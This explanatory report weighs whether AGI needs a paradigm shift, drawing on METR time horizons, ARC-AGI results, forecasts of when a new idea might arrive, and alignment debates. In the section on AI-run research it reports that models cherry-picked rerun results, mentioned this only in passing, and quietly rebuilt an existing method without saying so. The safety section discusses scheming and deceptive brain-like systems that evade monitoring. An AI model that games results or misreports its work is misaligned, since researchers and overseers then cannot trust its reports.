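### What a gain in efficiency can't show

On these numbers, a large gain does not necessarily imply a large change in method. The largest gain in language models came from a paradigm shift, but rebalancing model size and data and training reasoning models were modest changes that also helped a great deal. Someone who expects incremental progress can cite these two modest changes, but the record up to 2023 would look very different without the paradigm shift.

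The measure itself has a limit that matters more for AGI. Gundlach and colleagues note that a compute-equivalent gain is undefined if the older method stops improving before it reaches the chosen level of performance, because no amount of computation would be enough. This applies to the forgetful bookkeeping model, which would still forget however much computation was used to train it. Giving it a memory would produce no finite gain on a test of memory, and perhaps no gain at all on a test of prediction. If AGI needs abilities that current methods lack completely, past efficiency gains are a poor guide to how large the missing changes will be.

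Researchers may also fail to notice a large change when they have one. Sutskever's point that people can test new ideas on small computers is true of some ideas, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM shrinks with less computation. Extended downwards, the two fitted curves cross at around 10^13 operations, below which the LSTM would look like the better design. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better. A laboratory that tests every idea on small models first would discard such a method and keep the tweaks that help a little at every size.

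## How far current methods have been pushed by the end of 2026

Efficiency gains let a method achieve the same performance with fewer resources. Whether current methods can lead to AGI depends more on the tasks they cannot do at all, and there were far fewer of those by the end of 2026 than at the start of the year.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's Claude model in about six weeks. The hypothesis, from 1859, is a statement about where a certain function equals zero, and it determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), the proof ran to roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every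 step of a proof. The organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the proof the next day. Luke Sernau and collaborators have since cut it to about 76,000 lines.

Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problem, are different, as Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979.

These results are strong evidence against the view that language models only recombine what people have written. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because mathematics suits current methods unusually well. Lean can check a proof without human judgement, so a model can keep trying for as long as its developer can afford. On 25 November a physicist who works at Stanford and OpenAI posted an 83-page quantum theory of gravity that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. No program can check whether that theory is true, and physicists are still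 arguing about it. VentureBeat also notes that people still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies. Two weeks after a model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Hassabis complained that models cannot come up with a hypothesis like it.

### The length of task a model can finish

Famous results don't show what a model can usually do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed a more general measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time.

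METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the human times. The curve has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

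Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and k is 1, the model should complete 80% of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours and 20% of those that take 108 hours.

In March 2025 the best model METR had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. METR's first estimate was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold a year. There was no sign of a slowdown by November, although *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, had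 argued that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets and they could no longer expand it so quickly.

People often misread these numbers. A horizon of 27 hours is about three and a half eight-hour days, though *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as about a working week. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. The people METR times come to each task with no background, as a new employee would, so an experienced employee might need much less than 27 hours. A model's chance of success can also be far from even on a task near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third of them and always failed at another third.

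The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's earlier analysis and allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the new tasks have the same problem, the true value of the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

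Multiplying a task's length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for models than two-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Some of the growth in time horizons before 2025 was therefore easier than it looked. But the rise from 50 minutes to 27 hours happened entirely above the range where difficulty is nearly flat, so that flatness can't account for it.

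Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with this progress, though less than they sometimes think. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too low because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours), as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November figure was close to her original guess, but METR had added harder tasks in the meantime, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

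### Work that no program can mark

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's new tests include some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Epoch AI found something similar when it gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including the two that lead its general index of ability. None of them met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, as Hong's article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported in 2026.

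OpenAI and Google have published estimates of how long a task their models can complete in the companies' own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares these estimates with the time horizons that METR's trend would imply for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the implied horizons are 33 times OpenAI's estimate and 41 times Google's.

Some gap is to be expected, because METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every 3.6 months, real work would be only a year and a half behind if it followed the same trend. Naam doubts that it does. He reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, but if the difference persists, it will be a serious problem for Amodei's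 view that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to work that is harder to check.

### The ARC tests

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns something new, and he designed his ARC puzzles to measure this. Models did very badly at first on each of the three versions.

ARC-AGI-1, from November 2019, contains 1,000 of the coloured-grid puzzles described earlier. The test-taker has two attempts to produce the answer grid exactly. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, report that the best systems stayed below 20% until 2024. Pretraining larger models had not helped much, but extra computation on each puzzle at the time of use did. A team called the ARChitects reached 53.5% through test-time training, in which a program briefly trains its network on variations of the puzzle's own examples before it answers. In December 2024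 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 passed 85%, for about $4,500 a puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for about $12 a puzzle, and the cost fell largely because it made fewer attempts in parallel. Workers whom researchers recruited online solved 77% on average.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The format is the same, but the rules have several steps, each depending on the result of the one before, and may apply differently in different contexts. This makes the answer much harder to find by trying every short program. In the 2025 competition, where entries must run offline on limited hardware, the winner scored 24.03%. Companies without those limits scored higher, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% by February 2026. Many of the gains came from refinement loops, in which a system proposes a solution, tests it against the examples,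 and revises it until it fits them.

At that point, Vahdati and colleagues concluded from the drop in scores between successive versions that AI systems have "fundamental limitations" in how they combine rules. Ten months later, Yi-Chia Chen won the series' first Grand Prize with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), and three other teams passed 85%. The average person who took ARC-AGI-2 scored 60%. In hindsight, the drop was weak evidence of a fundamental limit, because ARC Prize builds each version around what current systems get wrong, and scores will fall at first whether or not the weakness is fundamental.

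No single invention seems to explain the improvement. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several agents write and test programs separately, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. The underlying language model has 176 billion parameters, too many for the contest's hardware, so Frieder removed some of its sub-networks, stored others at three bits per parameter, and trained the smaller model to imitate the original. Frieder attributes the result to many such choices combined.

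ARC-AGI-3, released in full in March 2026 after a preview in 2025, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% under more generous ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's rules as logical statements and made up its own shorthand for planning moves.

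Unfamiliar interactive tasks were among the clearest failures of current methods in the spring of 2026, but by the autumn they were at most a partial failure. ARC Prize plans a fourth version of its benchmark for early 2027, with tasks that require a new idea.

### Learning after release

Developers still freeze a model's parameters before release. ARC-AGI-3 indirectly measures how much this matters, because ARC Prize runs the same model in two ways. In the standard version, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software condenses the record when it gets too long.

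GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but did badly at these simple games. In July, OpenAI found that the model's score tripled when it kept its reasoning and condensed the record. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

The latest scores, from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and from ARC Prize's September report, show the same thing:

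| Model | Notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A model that has to rely on its notes loses between 30 and 48 points. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score with notes only, 81.2%, which suggests that some models write better notes than others.

A defender of incremental progress can point out that the results in the right-hand column required no change to anyone's network. But the games are short, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model could learn a job over the six months that Patel's video editors take to learn his tastes. Nguyen's complaint that the field has no good benchmark for long-term learning still seems fair.

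### The appetite for data

The language model Chinchilla (2022) was trained on roughly 5,000 times as much text as a person encounters by the age of twenty. Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times what a person encounters by that age. This is the only shortfall in the debate that has clearly grown, because developers have improved their models partly by training them on more text.

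The ARC competitions show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. A person works from the handful of examples in each puzzle and whatever they have learned in life. Vahdati and colleagues report that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

There are signs that AI systems can learn from less. CompressARC, which has only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining, learned from each puzzle while trying to solve it, and solved 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1. In 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Both systems can only do grid puzzles, so they don't show how to make a general model learn from less.

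### The argument between Marcus and Alexander

People have been predicting the limits of language models for years, and one of the better-documented arguments took place in 2022. The blogger Scott Alexander had noticed that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would publish questions that a language model got wrong, and a later, larger model would get most of them right. In 2020, for example, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who had poured a spoonful of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die, a mistake that models stopped making long ago.

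Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he had never treated such failures as proof, only as evidence that the field should look at alternatives. He put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, compared with Alexander's 60%. He put the chance that AI needs to manipulate symbols, as logic and ordinary programs do, at 80%, compared with Alexander's 34%. He gave less than a 20% chance that scaling the existing kinds of network would be enough for AGI. He also accepted Alexander's bets on the paradigm shift and on symbols.

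Marcus lost most of the arguments over individual failures. Whether scale alone would have been enough is harder to settle, because nobody ran the test he proposed. He promised to admit his mistake on video if a "GPT-10" that was exactly like GPT-3, only bigger, could read whole novels, watch films, and answer subtle questions about the characters. OpenAI instead tuned GPT-3's successors on human feedback, trained them to reason, and gave them tools. Marcus can argue that the failures disappeared because companies stopped relying on scale alone, as he had advised, though Alexander can reply that these changes were hardly revolutionary.

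Their disagreement now depends on what counts as a paradigm shift. Marcus said he would count a system in which the language model is only one component, with a memory where it can write and look up symbolic statements. Frieder's agent for ARC-AGI-3 comes very close to this. It records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, and rereads them later. But it consists of an ordinary language model and a folder of files, so the change is incremental by the definition used here. Marcus had warned that if the first AGI were half language model and half symbolic system, both sides would be tempted to declare victory.

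Marcus's forecast about symbols has held up better than his forecast about the size of the change. Frieder's agents write programs to solve grid puzzles, and Alpöge and Claude used Lean, a fully symbolic tool. But in both cases the language model writes the code, so the neural and symbolic parts don't have quite the equal roles that Marcus imagined.

In the same year Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not exist by 2029, and Musk did not reply. Marcus proposed five tasks to settle the bet. One was to convert ordinary written proofs into a form that a program can check, and AI now seems close to doing that. Another was to cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is no evidence that AI can do that.

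### A bet on the transformer

In another wager, the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle bet fellow computer scientist Sasha Rush that a "transformer-like" model would still lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027.

With less than a month to go, Frankle looks very likely to win the bet. Leading companies no longer publish their designs in full, but there is no public evidence that any of them has stopped using attention. Rush's best chance is probably a dispute over what counts as "transformer-like". Many newer models have each token attend to only some of the earlier ones, and some replace most of their attention layers with layers closer to Mamba. A model with attention in only a quarter of its layers might reasonably be classed as transformer-like or not.

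The bet is weaker evidence about incremental progress than it seems, though, because it concerns only the architecture. Training models to reason greatly changed what they could do without changing the architecture, so it doesn't affect whether Frankle wins. A win for him will count against those who expected a new architecture by now, but it won't show whether progress came through scale or through repairs.

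### Two readings

People who think current methods are enough can make a strong case from the speed of this progress. Systems needed about five years to pass 80% on ARC-AGI-1, about eleven months on ARC-AGI-2, and about six months on ARC-AGI-3, if models may keep their reasoning. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google goes further and argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models. He says predicting text takes so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser also quotes OpenAI's suggestion that Astra may be AGI or close to it.

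Musser's sceptics think the same systems lack something. Ben Goertzel, who helped found the field of AGI research, uses Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster and without a creative spark. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person, whereas current systems have read far more. The sceptics could add that companies can train directly for anything a program can mark, so systems can be expected to do well on such tests quickly. Sutskever made this point with his example of the student who practised for 10,000 hours.

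AGI, as defined here, must be able to do nearly all the intellectual tasks people can. Models that fail to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own staff don't qualify, so Agüera y Arcas is wrong about the date. But many sceptics have had to withdraw predictions such as "it cannot work out the rules of an unfamiliar game", and claims such as "it lacks a creative spark" are much harder to test. The best test would be whether scores on work that people have to judge are rising as fast as scores on work that programs can mark. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well, but researchers haven't measured such tasks for long enough to say how fast.

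### Whether these are still the methods of 2022

At the end of 2022, the best systems were transformers that developers had pretrained on human text and tuned on human feedback before freezing their weights. As far as is publicly known, this is still true of the leading systems. Developers have since added large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, long chains of reasoning before each answer, tools such as code interpreters and proof checkers, and software that manages what a model remembers during a task.

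ARC Prize (2025) considers reasoning systems as important as the invention of language models, and Vahdati and colleagues call the move from larger pretraining runs to computation at the time of use a paradigm shift. By the definition used in this report, however, the move was incremental.

The repairs were also necessary, at least for these results. GPT-4.5 showed that a larger pretraining run couldn't replace the new stage of reinforcement learning. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 30 points lower on ARC-AGI-3 when its earlier reasoning isn't retained. A 2022 system with a thousand times the computation would probably have written excellent essays but still got stuck on the first level of an ARC-AGI-3 game. The record since 2022 therefore fits a series of repairs better than pure scaling, though the repairs only worked on models that were already very large.

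Nobody has replaced frozen parameters or pretraining on huge amounts of human text, the two parts that Sutton would remove. They are closely tied to the two shortfalls that have improved least, learning over months and learning from little data. Developers have so far worked around these shortfalls very successfully by giving models better notes and more text, but neither workaround has made a general model learn the way a new employee does.

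## How soon a missing idea could arrive, and what that means for safety research

Even if AGI needs a new idea, it isn't necessarily far away, because nobody knows when the idea will turn up. People who think AGI needs one often conclude that it must be far away. In May 2026 Scott Alexander, the blogger who had argued with Marcus about scaling, estimated the wait for a new idea in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*.

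### A wait as long as the last one

Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so his median wait for another advance of that size is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so his median wait for an advance that large is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within five.

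These figures follow if the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. If the last advance came a years ago and the next one comes t years from now, that share is a/(a + t). This gives:

chance of waiting longer than t = a/(a + t)

With a = 9, the chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, so the chance of the idea arriving within three years is 25%. The chance of waiting more than nine years is 9/18, or 50%.

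The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81. Alexander notes that the rule has a heavy tail, but he quotes only the early dates because he wants to show that sceptics about language models have no reason to relax. Someone who wanted to reassure people could quote the 27-year figure instead.

His own list of milestones, which has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and deep learning in 2010, shows how far off the rule can be. In 1968 the rule would have given a median wait of one year, but the real wait was 42. In 2009 it would have given 42 years, but the real wait was one. Under the rule, each of these outcomes had a chance of about 2% (1/43). People also tend to ask about the next breakthrough during a boom, soon after the last one, so the present may not be a random moment. If it isn't, the rule's estimates will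 tend to be too short.

A different rule gives almost the same answer for the next few years, though. Suppose advances as large as the transformer arrive at random, once every nine years on average, regardless of when the last one came. The chance of one within three years is 28% (1 − e^(−3/9)). The chance of waiting more than 27 years falls to 5%, so the choice of rule matters mainly for distant dates.

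### Which advance to count from

The choice of milestone matters much more. Here is what the formula gives for five of those on Alexander's list, counting from 2026:

| Advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chains of reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Tuning on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 71% |
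| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

Alexander counts from the transformer because LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong there. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. Counting from the transformer is reasonable for LeCun, whose proposed system consists of transformers that learn in a new way. Byrnes wants a different learning algorithm, so the last row may suit him better. The formula gives no answer for Deutsch, who wants a theory of how people create explanations, because no such theory has arrived yet to provide a date to count from.

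Alexander also treats the chance of any transformer-sized advance as the chance of the one AGI needs. If only half of such advances would supply the missing piece, his 25% chance within three years drops to about 13%.

He answers two objections. The first is that researchers have already made the easy discoveries. He replies that fields also gain researchers, that AI has gained them faster than any science before it, and that AI systems will soon be doing research too. He therefore expects the next advance to come sooner than the formula implies. But he later writes that leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models still improve with scale. If he is right, most of the extra researchers are not looking for a new paradigm.

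The second objection is that a new method would take years to become useful. The transformer appeared five years before ChatGPT, but Alexander says that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computers now exist. This reply seems right for a method that runs well on today's chips, but it could be wrong for one that runs badly on them, as Hinton's capsule networks did.

If scaling stops working, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while companies try existing proposals. Progress would then continue from where language models stopped, at about the same rate. For this to happen, someone must already have proposed the right idea, and the new method must quickly become about as capable as the old one. JEPAs can already move objects with a real robot arm, but none can write software, so LeCun's proposal doesn't meet the second condition yet.

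### Byrnes's picture of a sudden arrival

In 2025 Byrnes described a future in which progress does not continue at the same rate. He believes that language models will never reach AGI and that somebody will discover the learning algorithm the cortex runs. He puts this "probably 5 to 25 years" away. He expects the work to come from researchers who experiment with toy problems and publish openly, and doesn't think they will need a large company's data centres.

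He thinks very little work will remain once the new design does anything that looks like a step towards AGI. He guesses that reaching superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field, would then take between zero and 30 person-years of research. By his account, *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid progress, estimates the same stretch at millions of person-years. He puts the calendar time at two years at most, and thinks a single training run could take a system from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence within a week.

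His reason is that the new design would learn from its own experience rather than by copying people. A language model picks up human abilities from text, so it becomes useful early, but human text gives it no obvious way to go much further. A system that learns from experience starts with no abilities and looks unimpressive for most of the time it is learning. AlphaZero took a great deal of effort to reach the level of a skilled human player, and then very little more to pass it. Byrnes also argues that the rise would be gradual only if some bottleneck let a system do impressive work but held it back from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think what that bottleneck would be.

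One reply from critics is that technologies with a lot of money at stake rarely leap ahead, because so many people are already looking for the next improvement. The AI Impacts study of past technologies supports this to a degree, and Byrnes concedes it. He offers a few exceptions that people could have invented years earlier, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin, and a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025, but none of these had thousands of well-paid researchers looking for it.

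Byrnes also argues that a simple idea can take a long time to find. Many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work, and researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data before Judea Pearl and others developed a simple framework. These examples suggest that people could have missed a simple algorithm for intelligence, but they don't show that one exists.

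Another reply is that people would see weaker versions first, because somebody will have part of the algorithm before anyone has all of it, and that part should already be useful. Byrnes answers that a partial version has to compete with language models, and will attract little money or attention until it does something they can't. This is plausible, since the transformer would have looked worse than the LSTM in a small enough experiment. But on this argument the early versions would still exist, even though people would probably overlook them. Anyone who follows the work on JEPA or on Sutton's OaK can already watch for them.

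Neuroscientists have also long studied the cortex without finding its algorithm. If they have been searching seriously for 60 years, Alexander's formula gives them a 14% chance (10/70) of finding it in the next ten. But until recently, researchers could not afford to test such ideas at full size. One of Byrnes's critics estimated that a human brain does roughly 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, about half as many as it took to train Chinchilla. In 2025 that much computation cost about $200,000, and the critic expected the price to fall to about $30,000 in five years. Even so, the critic thought these reasons alone justified at most about a 25% chance of a much better paradigm within ten years.

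### Whether AI could find the idea

Byrnes expects language models to help with research the way search engines and programming tools do, without becoming researchers themselves. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether language models are already researchers.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by Epoch AI in which models had to reinvent SDPO, a technique people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had finished training before the SDPO paper could be included in their training data. Each got 3,000 hours on graphics chips, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

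Neither came close. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at equal training times and left out gains it did not credit to Sol, the figure was 15%, and that gain apparently came from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments and reported the best results, which can make a useless method look good. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be, on average, about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Both models noted this problem in their recorded reasoning but did the reruns anyway. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its final report mentioned them only in passing.

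Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better but still did not match SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several experiments went badly, so a model can have the right idea and still fail to make it work.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a less tightly defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics chips. One question was about the personalities that language models can take on, and the other was about how to detect when a model trained on tables of data is seeing a different kind of data. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions,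 and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The two agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this in advance expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both began with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

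This habit would be especially harmful in a search for a new paradigm, because an agent that gives up after one small experiment would probably discard an idea whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's does.

Both tests are small. Epoch AI used one invention, and Kirgis and colleagues used two papers, with graders who knew they were reading work written by AI. Repeating one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have come out since. SDPO is also a modest improvement to an existing stage of training. If models can't yet reinvent it, they probably can't invent the transformer's successor either, though they may improve enough to do so before long.

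Mathematics gives some reason to expect this. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply. Jeannot still considers it unproven that AI can produce a paradigm shift. A new learning algorithm is harder to check than a proof but easier than a theory of gravity. Someone can train a network with it and measure the result, but each attempt costs money, and a small test may mislead.

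Kirgis and colleagues also had each agent send its drafts to a second AI agent for review. This reviewer never accepted a draft, and it noticed many of the faults that the human experts found. An outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. If the stricter reviewer can tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts as a reward to train agents to do better. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

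### How much AI already speeds up its own development

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and reported that AI was taking over some parts of the work while people remained involved.

On 29 November the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks.

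The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* uses "recursive self-improvement" for a process that needs no people. Kavukcuoglu meant that AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors, and Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he did not say the process runs by itself. AI can also be a major factor in progress without speeding it up, if research would otherwise have slowed as it became harder. Releasing four versions of one generation quickly does not necessarily mean that discoveries are coming faster.

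The evidence from Anthropic points to a larger effect. METR had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

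Even a doubling may not bring a new paradigm twice as soon. The Decoder reports that Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, which leaves the shifts to people. Suppose half the time needed to find a new method is spent writing code and running experiments, and half deciding what to try. If AI makes the first half ten times faster and leaves the second unchanged, the whole search goes about 1.8 times faster (1/(0.05 + 0.5)). No matter how much faster the first half became, the whole search would always be less than twice as fast.

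Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, draws a similar distinction between AI as a tool and AI as a population of new researchers. In a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he described most current uses as tools. Chip designers once drew circuits by hand and now use software that does far more than they could, but progress in chips did not explode as a result. He expects the first fully automated researchers to be expensive and inefficient, so any explosion in the pace of research would come years after they arrive.

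Faster incremental work could bring a new paradigm closer in another way, though. If current methods have a limit, developers will reach it sooner, and according to Alexander, that is when they will start looking seriously for alternatives.

### What safety research can prepare for

Safety researchers have to decide now which kind of system to study. Much of their work is on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. If AGI needs a new design, some of what they have learned from language models may no longer apply.

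Christiano's 2016 argument about prosaic AGI was mainly about this choice. He expected any AGI to use many of the same techniques as the systems people already had, so problems with those techniques would carry over. He thought working with a concrete model was useful even for someone sure that at least one qualitative change was coming. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work matters about ten times as much if powerful AI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later. AGI that arrives early is more likely to use methods like today's, because there is less time to replace them.

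Christiano gave a limit on how much researchers lose by not knowing the design in advance. If the most likely design has a 25% chance, researchers who work on it have a 25% chance of working on the right problem, so certainty would make their work at most four times as valuable. A factor of four is not a good enough reason to wait for years. But the argument requires that people can already work on the most likely design. For someone who gives all existing designs together a 5% chance, the factor is at least 20, and the argument is much less persuasive.

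Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, disagreed with Christiano for a different reason. By his account, they thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, and that people would need to understand intelligence much more deeply before they could build a safe AGI. They feared that engineers could build AGI without a theory of intelligence and would then be unable to control it, whereas Deutsch thinks AGI cannot be built without such a theory.

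Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because the claim covers every approach anyone might try. He added that if the MIRI researchers were right, it would be important to find out early, since governments and companies would then have to agree not to build such systems. This is a good reason to work on the problem, but it doesn't show that the work will succeed.

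Byrnes expects brain-like systems to be far more prone to scheming and deception than language models, partly because they would not learn by imitating people. They would also keep learning after release, so a system might fail to understand something during a safety test and work it out a month later. Rules that rely on monitoring large data centres would do little if tens of thousands of groups could afford to train such a system. And if superintelligence follows the first impressive results within two years, researchers have to prepare while the design still looks useless. Byrnes is studying what neuroscientists already know about human motivation, which researchers can do without the algorithm.

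Shah disagrees with most of this. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he gave a very rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry most about the long-term future. His main reason was that he expected AI to develop gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically, and researchers would find and correct the causes. He gave the example of fairness, where people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly and a large field of research grew up to fix the problem. He put the chance of AGI within two decades at about 50%, but he did not assume that methods would stay the same, and gave only a 30–40% chance that it would come through essentially current techniques.

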